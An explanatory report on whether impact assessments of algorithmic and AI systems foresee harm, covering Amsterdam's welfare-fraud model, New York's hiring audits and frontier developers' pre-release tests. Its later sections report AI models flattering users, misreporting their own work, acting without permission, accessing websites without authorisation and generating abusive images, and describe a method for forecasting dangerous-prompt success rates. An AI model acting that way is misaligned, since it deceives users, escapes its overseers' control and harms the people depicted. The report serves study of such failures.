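Congress might override both state laws. The proposed Great American AI Act would set federal safety rules for frontier models and displace a wide range of state AI laws (Bullock, 2026, *Congress Should Do Something*). Bullock called it the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought the loss of state laws would make the bill as written harmful on balance.

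The EU's Digital Services Act separately requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their risks every year. They must also do so before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. Companies first decide for themselves which features qualify, but the European Commission can disagree. In 2024 it opened proceedings against TikTok for launching a rewards programme in France and Spain without assessing it first, and TikTok withdrew the programme. Under the July 2026 regulation, these assessments are also the starting point for judging an AI system built into a platform of that size, such as a chatbot inside a social network.

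| | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | Digital Services Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who assesses | Signatories with the most powerful models | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | As in California | The largest platforms and search engines |
| Which harms | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, manipulation | Catastrophes above a set size | Much as in California | Illegal content and harm to rights, elections, health or children |
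| Published? | A summary, where it helps to reduce risk | The framework and a summary of results | The framework and other disclosures | Yes, after an audit and with redactions |
| Who reviews it | The AI Office, and usually outside evaluators | No outside review required | A new state office oversees developers | An independent auditor and the Commission |
| What triggers an update | New evidence, or six months for the most capable models | Yearly for the framework, or a new model | Much as in California | One year, or a new critical feature |
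| Can a bad result stop deployment? | Yes, by the company's own criteria | Only if the company's framework provides for it | As in California | No automatic ban, but the platform must reduce the risk |
| Status in December 2026 | Voluntary, but the underlying duties are in force | In force | Starts January 1, 2027 | In force |

### Predicting harm, testing for hazards and publishing a policy

These rules, often all called impact assessments, impose different requirements. A duty to predict harm requires an organisation to state what its system will do to people, as the welfare office did in its forecast about seasonal workers' claims. Article 27 and California's privacy rules come closest to this duty, but an organisation can comply with either without making such a precise prediction.

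A test for a named hazard produces a measurement. A developer might find that its model correctly answers 40 of 100 hard questions about growing dangerous viruses. Another laboratory can repeat the test before anyone gets hurt. But the result describes the model under test conditions, so someone still has to judge what people will do with it after release. Tests also cover only the named hazards. A model that gave millions of people slightly wrong advice about their medicines would fall outside California's definition of catastrophic risk, no matter how many of them it harmed over the years.

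Publishing a policy commits the company to following it. If the company promises not to release any model that answers more than 50 of those questions, an auditor can compare the model's score with the release date. But checking compliance is a poor way to find out whether the company foresaw harm, because it could keep its promise and still cause a harm it never considered, or break the promise without hurting anyone. The state laws for frontier models rely mainly on the duty to publish a policy and follow it, while the EU Code combines this duty with required testing.

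All three duties depend on the company's cooperation, because it has most of the expertise and information. Selbst (2021), in *An Institutional View Of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, expected this to weaken any requirement to consider harms early and reduce them, since companies also want to make money and avoid liability. But Selbst thought the documents could still help regulators learn, even if companies only partly complied. On that view, Colorado's new law may have preserved something useful by requiring developers to keep version numbers and logs of changes for at least three years. An auditor would need those records to work out which version of a system had caused a harm.

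## Have assessments of automated decision systems found the harms that mattered?

The best-documented case is Smart Check, a model that Amsterdam built to select welfare applications for investigation. City officials knew from the start that it might discriminate. They assessed it on paper, tested it on past applications and then piloted it on new ones. The tests on past applications showed that the model was unfair to applicants with foreign nationality. The city corrected this, but in the pilot the model appeared to be unfair to women and Dutch nationals, which the city had not expected.

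Most organisations have made far less information available to check. Students who looked for the bias audits that New York City requires of employers using automated hiring tools found them at 18 of 391 employers.

### What Amsterdam assessed

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can pass the application to investigators, who may ask for bank records, summon the applicant or visit the home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to a city adviser's figures in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the first screening. It expected to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of investigations. It also projected that Smart Check would save €2.4 million a year and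 spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

Officials had a strong reason to be careful. A national algorithm for detecting childcare benefit fraud had contributed to wrongful accusations against nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, and the Dutch government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. The model scored each application on 15 facts, such as the applicant's assets and earlier benefit claims, and flagged any score above 0.56. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid facts that could stand in for them, such as postal codes. They also chose a type of model that lets people see how each fact affects the score.

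The city's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, lists a data protection impact assessment, a human rights assessment, an AI impact assessment, a security check and an ethics guide. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project.

The Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 welfare recipients, advocates and others, advised the city. In March 2022 it told the city to stop Smart Check, arguing that the system would harm people's rights without adding much value, according to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research site. Since only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent, the Council thought it disproportionate to run everyone's personal data through a model. The city dropped some of the variables the Council objected to, including age, and continued the project.

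### How the city corrected the model

In 2022 Amsterdam ran Smart Check on applications from the previous year. Investigators rechecked the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the first version's results, which vary with the measure of fairness used.

| Measure | Dutch nationals | Other nationals |
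| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of applicants with no problem who were flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flagged applicants who had no problem | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three rows suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the last suggests bias against Dutch applicants. Both can be true because the two groups had different rates of problems, at least as the investigators judged them. The percentages imply that about 47 in 100 Dutch applicants and 60 in 100 non-Dutch applicants had something worth investigating. When the rates differ, an imperfect model cannot be equally fair on every measure.

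The city chose the measure in the second row because it wanted to spread needless investigations evenly. By that measure, people without Dutch nationality were about 30 percent more likely to be wrongly flagged. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one, and men were 14 percent more likely than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which organisations seldom do, and found that they instead wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

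To correct the model, the data scientists changed how much each past case counted in training. Among applications with problems, they gave less weight to applicants with a non-Western nationality and more to those with a Western one. Among applications without problems, they did the reverse. This weakened the link in the training data between the circumstances of non-Western applicants and problems.

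The city corrected the model only for nationality. Afterwards the two nationality groups had almost equal shares of wrongly flagged people, and in the city's internal tests the model was 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap between men and women remained, and the gap between parents and other applicants grew.

### What the pilot showed

The live pilot ran in the spring and summer of 2023 and covered nearly 1,600 applications. (It began in April according to the city, and in June according to Lighthouse Reports.) A flagged applicant could now face a real investigation.

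Smart Check led to more investigations than before and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications with problems. The bias had also changed direction. The system was 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than other applicants.

The excess of investigations arose because more than half of the cases in the training data had problems, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7 percent of the people they screened. Suppose a model catches 80 percent of problem applications and wrongly flags 20 percent of the rest. If half of 1,000 applications have problems, it flags 500 people, 400 of them (80 percent) correctly. If only 7 percent have problems, it flags 242 people, 56 of them (23 percent) correctly. Lighthouse thinks the city could easily have flagged fewer people by raising the threshold, but found the reversal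 of the bias harder to explain.

The city's research site is more favourable, reporting that Smart Check seemed to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The sources also disagree about whether caseworkers independently screened the same applications as the model. The Pulitzer Center article describes a human review alongside the model, but Lighthouse reports that the model fully replaced the old screening. If Lighthouse is right, the city could compare the pilot's results only with caseworkers' results on earlier applicants, who may have differed from those in the pilot.

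Lighthouse's account probably deserves more weight because Lighthouse obtained the pilot results broken down by group. However, it relied on the city to run the analysis, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier figures.

On bias, the two accounts may be compatible, because the pilot was small. If it covered 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flagged a tenth of them overall, a 22 percent gap would mean that about 88 women and 72 men were wrongly flagged. A gap at least that large would arise by chance nearly one time in five. If the model wrongly flagged a fifth of applicants instead, it would arise by chance only about one time in 20. The city had good reason to worry about bias against women, but perhaps not enough data from the pilot to establish it.

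Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the project in November 2023. The city had not been able to rule out unintended discrimination, which was a condition for continuing. Some staff wanted another year to improve the model. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

Caseworkers could not have met that condition either. The city went back to a method that, by its own analysis, wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. These same groups fared worse in the pilot.

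### Who foresaw what

Smart Check is unusual because officials, an outside expert and representatives of the people affected all recorded their expectations before the pilot. The table compares these expectations with the results, using Lighthouse's account where the sources conflict.

| Before the pilot | What happened | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The city predicted fewer investigations. | There were more. | Wrong |
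| The city predicted that the model would find problem applications better than staff. | It did about as well. | Wrong |
| The city predicted more equal treatment on almost every sensitive characteristic. | Women and Dutch nationals fared worse. | Probably wrong |
| The city's test found bias against foreign nationals. | That bias did not return after the correction. | Fix after a prediction |
| The Participation Council predicted little added value. | The model brought little or no improvement. | Hit |
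| Hans de Zwart, an outside adviser, warned that correcting one bias could leave others hidden. | Other gaps appeared, though not the ones he gave as examples. | Partly right |
| The city did not examine effects on parents. | Applicants with children were more likely to be wrongly flagged. | Miss |

Amsterdam's main predictions were specific enough to check, unlike those in many impact statements, but they were mostly wrong. Forecasters in the environmental audits also usually identified the right topics but had trouble with the details. Amsterdam was right to look for discrimination by nationality, but wrong about which nationality would suffer. A vaguer warning that "the model may treat nationalities differently" would have counted as correct in both 2022 and 2023.

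The critics did better, although their predictions were easier to get right. Many new systems bring little improvement, so a sceptic who predicts this every time will often be correct. The Council's main objection was that the city should not profile welfare applicants to catch a few irregularities. This was a matter of principle, which no pilot could have proved right or wrong. One project is too little evidence to judge whether welfare recipients generally foresee harms better than data scientists.

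Running the model on real applications revealed its bias against foreign nationals, the most useful discovery before the pilot. The fairness researcher Hilde Weerts argues in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination* that one can only really determine discrimination after it has occurred. Amsterdam's test is a partial exception, since it exposed wrongful flags without leading to any investigations.

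The city seems to have checked the corrected model against the same batch of applications that had revealed the bias, which is an easier test than a new batch. It could have run another trial without consequences on several thousand new applications, which might have shown the excess of investigations and the new gaps before they affected anyone.

Other governments did less. Rotterdam told Lighthouse that it had never tested whether its welfare-fraud model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and France's social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias. Journalists found that Rotterdam's system was biased against women, parents and people who were not native Dutch speakers, and the city eventually suspended it.

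### Missing assessments

A public body with a legal duty to assess its systems may not do so, or may do so badly. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* reported that the police did not check their crime-forecasting system for bias. The National Office for Identity Data had not assessed the data protection consequences of an algorithm that judged passport photographs, and the office could not independently verify that it worked correctly.

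Canadian federal departments must publish their assessments, but early on some doubted how often departments completed them. Selbst raised the question in a 2021 draft of *An Institutional View Of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, citing a Globe and Mail report that the privacy commissioner thought National Defence had skirted the federal rules on AI. The published assessments can't show how often departments complied, because they leave out any system that should have had an assessment but didn't. Readers also can't tell from an old assessment whether the system has stayed the same or the department has neglected to update the assessment.

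A good framework for assessments doesn't guarantee that they will find the harms that matter, either. Amsterdam's audit office judged that the city's rules for managing algorithms dealt adequately with 49 of 61 relevant risks, according to the city government's reply, *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2023). The city wrote that reply in October 2023, a few weeks before it gave up on Smart Check. It agreed to give staff clearer instructions about which bias analysis to do and when, and to evaluate algorithms periodically.

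### New York's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires a yearly bias audit, which is narrower than an impact assessment. An employer that uses an automated tool to help decide whom to hire or promote must have an independent auditor check it for bias by race and sex. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool. It does not have to predict any harm or consider harms other than race and sex bias, such as the rejection of disabled applicants.

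The audit compares how often the tool selects people from each group:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The impact ratio for women is 0.40 ÷ 0.50, or 0.8. As a rule of thumb, US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer may publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without violating it.

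*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that, about five months after the law took effect, 155 student investigators checked 391 employers' websites for audits and notices. Eighteen employers (5 percent) had posted an audit, and 13 had posted a notice.

The other employers may have been complying with the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a human's. Two companies could use the same software and only one would need an audit, depending on how each describes its hiring process. Each employer decides whether its tool is covered and doesn't have to publish that decision. If an audit is missing, outsiders can't tell whether the employer has no such tool, has decided that its tool is not covered, or has ignored the law.

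Gerchick and colleagues kept searching until November 2024 and found 116 audits in 44 reports. These covered about 2 percent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, although nearly all of those companies use software to track applicants. (Not all such software falls under the law.)

In the 13 distinct audit reports that the students' study collected, 96 percent of the impact ratios were above 0.8. But employers could choose whether to publish, and those with poor results had more reason not to. Many audits also lacked information on applicants' race or sex. Suppose the tool in the earlier example also screened 40 people who did not state their sex, and advanced 10 of them. If all 40 were women, the tool would have advanced 50 of 140 women, or 36 percent, and the ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.71. Gerchick and colleagues found that many tools' ratios could fall below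 0.8 once they allowed for missing data in this way.

Another weakness is that, for tools that score applicants, the law has auditors count how many people in each group score above the median. If an employer interviews only the top 5 percent, women could do well on that count and still get hardly any interviews.

The audits are also hard to check later, because the city keeps no central collection and some employers replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address. One report disappeared from its website before Gerchick and colleagues had finished verifying their data.

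The law may still have prevented some harm. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found that some employers had avoided the tools altogether, even though the city was not enforcing the law. NEPA's defenders claim that environmental review has a similar deterrent effect. Whether applicants benefited depends on how fairly those employers' recruiters treat them, and no law requires anyone to audit the recruiters' decisions.

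### The state's review of enforcement

In December 2025 New York's state comptroller published an audit of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. The audit covered the first two years of enforcement, from July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the comptroller judged the enforcement "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate checks on employers.

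According to RiskTemplate's compliance guide *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the department had found one. Some of the 17 may not be actual violations, but the difference makes it harder to believe that so few employers had published audits only because few were required to.

According to the comptroller's summary, republished by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble when an employer neither disclosed its use of AI nor posted an audit. The department relied on complaints from applicants, who often don't know that software has screened them.

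Enforcement may now become stricter. Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, took over the department in 2026, and Mayor Zohran Mamdani has given it more money and staff. In November, WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) advised companies to list their automated hiring tools. The law firm expects a generally tougher approach, though most of the recent initiatives it describes concern prices, fees and subscriptions.

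### Two explanations for empty paperwork

One explanation is the profit motive and fear of liability that Selbst describes in *An Institutional View Of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*. Companies absorb new duties into their existing routines, so a company asked to think about harm will ask its lawyers how to comply at the lowest risk. Outside assessors may not help much, because they depend on companies for work and benefit from a reputation for being friendly to them.

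New York's experience fits this well. Publishing a bad audit gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue the employer for discrimination, while saying nothing carries little risk. The students' study puts the highest possible fine at $547,500 a year, based on one violation a day at $1,500. If an employer had a one in 17 chance of being caught, roughly what the comptroller's figures suggest, that fine would cost it about $32,000 a year on average. A discrimination case could cost far more. Consumer Reports' *New Research* quotes the researchers' suggestion that lawyers may therefore advise companies not to comply. (The law does not say whether each applicant counts as a separate violation. If so, the fines could be much larger.)

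The same argument explains much less about Amsterdam, which had no profit to protect. The city looked for unfavourable results, gave its code to journalists and stopped when the pilot went badly. Selbst limits the argument to private companies, so Amsterdam doesn't contradict it, but the case does show that an assessment can fail without any of these motives.

The other explanation concerns what assessors choose to measure. In *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments*, Watkins, Moss and colleagues (2021) distinguish harms, which people experience, from impacts, the measurable stand-ins that assessments use for them. For instance, a needless home visit is a harm, and the share of wrongly flagged applicants is an impact. Assessors have to choose some stand-in, and the results on it can be good while people suffer harms it doesn't capture. In *Assembling Accountability, from the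 Ground Up*, Moss, Singh and colleagues (2021) add that the worst outcome is for companies to choose the measures themselves, which they consider more dangerous than companies doing the measuring.

Amsterdam did not find that its model treated parents unfairly because it did not check for this. In New York, industry lobbying helped keep age, disability and pregnancy out of the audits, according to research cited by Gerchick and colleagues. An auditor there can therefore follow the rules without finding out that a tool rejects nearly everyone over 50.

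But the choice of measure can't explain Amsterdam's main surprise. Amsterdam had chosen to count wrongly flagged people by nationality and sex, among other things, and the pilot's results on that measure contradicted the city's expectations. The prediction may have failed because the new applicants differed from the old ones or because the first test was too small. Better measures would have caught the effect on parents, but more testing on new applications would probably have done more about the other problems.

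Consulting the people affected can reveal harms that the assessors would not have considered, but it doesn't oblige anyone to act on them. Watkins and colleagues warn against confusing public participation with accountability to the public. Amsterdam's Participation Council persuaded the city to remove some variables but could not make it reconsider the project. The elected city council did not hear about the pilot until the month it was scheduled to start.

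### Would lawsuits help?

Lawsuits under NEPA encouraged agencies to write long, defensive documents, which suggests a reason to keep assessments out of court. Local Law 144 avoids this problem by giving job applicants no right to sue under it. New York's audits were not padded, but there were very few of them in the first two years because the department responsible for enforcing the law seldom found violations.

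Applicants can still sue for discrimination under other laws, which gives employers another reason not to publish their audits. An employer that publishes a bad result risks a lawsuit, while one that publishes nothing faces hardly any such risk. Lawsuits under NEPA, by contrast, made it hard for an agency to skip a required statement.

Pressure can come from politics as well as the courts. No judge or regulator forced Amsterdam to stop. Groot Wassink told the council that he would have found a biased pilot very difficult to justify, and that other parties would have been right to criticise him. The childcare benefits scandal had made such criticism a credible threat. A private employer has no voters to answer to, and few reporters will ask how it screens applicants for warehouse jobs, so the pressure has to come from an active regulator or the prospect of a lawsuit.

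A law could let applicants sue over a missing audit but not over the quality of a published one. A judge can quickly check whether an audit exists, and a longer audit would not help the employer in court. For this to work, every employer would have to state publicly whether it uses a hiring tool and, if it considers the tool exempt, why. Otherwise applicants would face the same uncertainty as the student investigators. Lawmakers might also have to limit the use of published audits as evidence in discrimination cases, or employers with bad results would still rather risk a fine than publish them. But then an applicant rejected by a biased tool could no longer rely on the best evidence of the bias.

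## Have AI developers' pre-release assessments predicted what happened?

Developers of frontier models test each model before release and judge whether its risks are acceptable. These assessments, which developers often publish as system cards, have been better at measuring how a model responds to a given request than at predicting what people will do with it. OpenAI prepared mainly for political disinformation from GPT-3 but then found a much wider range of misuse. In 2025 it released a version of GPT-4o with a serious fault that it had no test for. The European Commission has been investigating how the social network X assessed the risks of its chatbot Grok. When GPT-6.1 Astra did badly in tests in 2026, OpenAI held it back, so the harm it would have done cannot be known.

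None of the developers in these cases published a forecast of how often the harm would occur. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have since developed ways to make numerical forecasts. OpenAI compared its forecasts with real use and found that they were typically off by a factor of 1.5 for fairly common misbehaviour. Very rare failures remain much harder to predict.

### GPT-2 and GPT-3

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, which wrote unusually fluent text for its time, but released only a small version. According to The Decoder, the company feared people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news. It released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. But OpenAI couldn't see what people did with the model once they had downloaded it. The warning may have been unfounded, or the delay may have helped.

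From June 2020, customers used GPT-3 through OpenAI's own servers, so the company could observe much more of what people did with it. According to Educative's *Navigating Risks*, the paper introducing GPT-3 had listed possible misuses, including misinformation, spam, phishing and fraudulent student essays.

OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reviews the first two years. The company had designed its rules and detection systems mainly around the risks it expected, such as misleading political content from GPT-3 and malware from Codex, a related model that writes code. It caught hundreds of people and groups trying to misuse GPT-3 for a wider range of purposes than it had expected, including promoting dubious medical products through spam and role-playing racist fantasies.

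The original list included spam, so an auditor who checked only the topics would count it as correctly predicted. But the list did not show which misuses would be common, and OpenAI had focused on misuses other than spam. Environmental impact statements have a similar weakness. They usually identify the right kinds of harm but predict their size less reliably.

The forecast also led OpenAI to limit how much text GPT-3 could produce at once, because earlier propagandists had written long misleading articles by hand. A pilot study then showed that the limit had little effect on how often users broke the rules. OpenAI came to think that short posts boosting misleading content might be the greater danger.

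None of this proves that the fear of disinformation was wrong. OpenAI could count only the misuse it detected, and a skilled propaganda team is presumably harder to catch than someone selling fake medicine. Some of the warnings were also conditional. *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models* (2020) predicted that extremists would probably succeed in using such models "in the absence of safeguards". OpenAI did add safeguards, so what happened with GPT-3 doesn't test that prediction. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023) still predicted that language models would let more people run propaganda campaigns and would tailor the messages better, but it gave no date, so the passage of time alone can't prove it wrong.

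### The GPT-4o update

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began giving ChatGPT users a new version of GPT-4o. It was clearly more sycophantic than the old one, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. On Sunday, April 27, the company changed the model's instructions in response, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

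OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company checked the update before release. Results from its standard tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users and high-stakes questions about subjects such as suicide. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it and staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

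Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether a few subjective doubts justified holding back an update that users liked. It released the update and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

OpenAI didn't foresee the harm under the definition in this report's opening section, because its testers sensed that something was wrong but did not say who might suffer or how. Their vague impression still turned out to be more useful than the numbers.

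The user trial was a poor test for sycophancy. People tend to approve of a model that agrees with them, so a sycophantic model can do well in a comparison based on approval. A larger trial would probably have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion.

Users' approval may also have helped cause the problem, because OpenAI had added their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals it used to train the model. It had also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the signal that had limited sycophancy.

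OpenAI learned from this mistake far faster than a mining company would. It began withdrawing the update four days after the release started and published a detailed explanation four days after that, on May 2. It promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch.

### Grok's image editing

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of X could ask Grok to alter photographs of real people, and some used it to undress women and children. *Musks Chatbot Grok verbreitet weiter sexualisierte Deepfakes* (Jaruszewski, 2026) reported on January 7 that Grok was still producing such images. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026), citing research by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, reports that at least 23,000 of the images were sexual abuse images of children.

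A test could easily have revealed that Grok would do this. Apps that undress people in photographs had existed since at least 2019, and a tester needed only a photo of a consenting adult and a one-line request. So many requests succeeded that the failure was hardly a rare one.

Whether X predicted the abuse is a separate question that bears on the European Commission's investigation under the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess a critical new feature before launching it. If X never assessed the feature, the harm was a miss because the company didn't look for it, and stricter enforcement of the duty to assess would help. If X predicted the abuse and launched the feature anyway, the assessment was a hit but didn't protect anyone. Regulators would then need to make the company act on what it had found.

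On December 3, 2026, Vergnolle still treated the investigation as an open test of whether the Act works. By then the EU had also banned AI tools that digitally undress people. Regulators still have to enforce the ban, but it doesn't depend on companies predicting what their users will do.

The Act's risk assessment requirement now also applies to OpenAI. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, reports that the Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines in August 2026. Anyone comparing such assessments with later events will be using documents that Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, describe as "legalistic, lengthy and often hard to understand". Tech Policy Press, where they write, built a tool that lets AI assistants search the documents.

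### GPT-6.1 Astra and the harm nobody can count

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but on September 28 it said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reported that the model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, but less honest than its immediate predecessor in telling users what it had and hadn't done. It was also worse than its immediate predecessor about pushing ahead without asking permission, and at times used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

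The tests found specific faults and the company acted on them, so this looks like a success for pre-release assessment. But it can't count as a correct forecast of harm, because the outcome needed to check it never occurred. Users might have caught most of the unauthorised actions in time, or the model might have deleted a hospital's records. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, but nobody can tell from its record what GPT-6.1 would have done.

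Shelving models also distorts the record of the other models a developer tests. Suppose a company assesses 20 models, shelves the four that do badly, and releases the other 16, two of which cause serious harm.

| If the company had released the four shelved models | Harmful models the tests identified | What outsiders can see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All four would have caused serious harm | 4 of 6 | Two misses and no hits |
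| None would have caused serious harm | 0 of 2 | Two misses and no hits |

The tests are quite good in the top row and useless in the bottom row, but outsiders see the same record in both cases. Critics therefore can't use a list of bad releases to show that testing fails, and the company can't claim that it averted four disasters. Audits of mines have the same gap because they leave out the mines that regulators refused to approve.

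Although GPT-6.1 was shelved, OpenAI could still run it on old conversations and count how often it exceeds its instructions. That would test the forecast of the model's behaviour, but not the forecast of harm to users.

Cancelling a release also does not prevent all harm, because a developer's own staff may use a model before the public does. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that, a week before the announcement, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions, including by accessing government websites without authorisation. Some risk therefore arises before the release decision that a pre-release assessment is meant to inform.

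### What 10,000 clean tests leave open

GPT-6.1's faults were common enough to appear in testing. But even carefully chosen tests may miss rare failures, because a popular model answers far more requests after release than anyone could test beforehand.

If a model fails in a share *p* of its uses, the chance that *n* random tests all go well is:

chance of a clean run = (1 − p)ⁿ

If 10,000 tests find no failures, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 in 10,000. At any higher rate, 10,000 tests would find no failures less than 5 percent of the time. For any large number of tests without a failure, the bound is roughly three divided by the number of tests. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the tests can't show that.

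| Tests without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in 100 million uses at that rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 300,000 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 3,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 100 |

If a failure occurs once in a million uses, a developer who runs 10,000 tests has a 99 percent chance of missing it, but it would occur about 100 times in 100 million uses. The developer would need about three million tests for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once before release.

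A hundred failures among 100 million replies would hardly justify delaying a release if they were flattery, but could be catastrophic if they were working instructions for a nerve agent.

These calculations assume that the tests are a random sample of real use, which they seldom are. Developers usually pick difficult or hostile requests, so passing every test can be more reassuring than the table implies, but only about the faults the tests were designed to detect. GPT-4o's flattery of its users, for example, could have gone undetected in any number of tests about weapons.

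### Extrapolating from the most dangerous prompts

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) looks at how close each prompt came to producing a failure, whereas an ordinary test records only whether the model failed. A model's replies to the same prompt vary, so a prompt that the model refuses today might produce an unwanted behaviour on the ten-thousandth attempt. The researchers call the chance that a given prompt produces the behaviour its elicitation probability, *p*.

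Most prompts have a tiny elicitation probability, and much of the risk comes from the few with the highest. Jones and colleagues found that these highest values tend to grow in a regular way as the number of prompts increases. They first convert each probability into a score:

score = −log(−log p)

Among the most dangerous prompts, the score then has a roughly straight-line relationship with how rare such prompts are. If one prompt in *n* scores at least this high, then:

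log(1/n) = a × score + b

The researchers estimate *a* and *b* from the ten highest scores in the test, then extend the line to larger values of *n*:

score = −(log n + b) ÷ a

(The paper prints log n − b in this last step, but the line before it gives log n + b.)

Suppose a developer tests 1,000 prompts. The top 1 percent have an elicitation probability of at least one in a million (10⁻⁶), and the most dangerous prompt reaches one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). Going from the most dangerous prompt in 100 to the most dangerous in 1,000 therefore shrinks the size of the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. If the straight line holds, each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts shrinks what remains of the exponent by a third.

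| Number of prompts | Exponent | Chance that the most dangerous prompt works | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | About 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | About 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| 1 million | 1.19 | About 1 in 15 | Forecast |

An ordinary test, with one attempt at each of the 1,000 prompts, would almost certainly have found no failure. The forecast is that someone who tried a million similar prompts would probably find one that causes a failure about once in 15 attempts.

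Many weak prompts can also add up to a serious risk. The chance of at least one failure when people try each of *n* prompts once is:

total risk = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

If 100,000 prompts each have a one in 100,000 chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 63 percent, even though no single prompt looks dangerous.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues generated prompts asking for instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They measured up to 1,000 prompts and forecast how dangerous the worst one would be among as many as 90,000. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value 86 percent of the time. Across all combinations of prompt counts and models, 72 percent of forecasts were that close.

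A forecast within a factor of ten is useful when the alternative is a test that finds no problem and so gives no warning. But the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If 72 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, the rest must typically have been off by a factor of more than 1,000. For most of these errors, both the predicted and actual probabilities were tiny, so the average absolute gap was less than two percentage points.

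The direction of the errors is more encouraging, because a developer deciding on a release would usually rather overestimate the danger than underestimate it. The method underestimated the danger in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the prompts.

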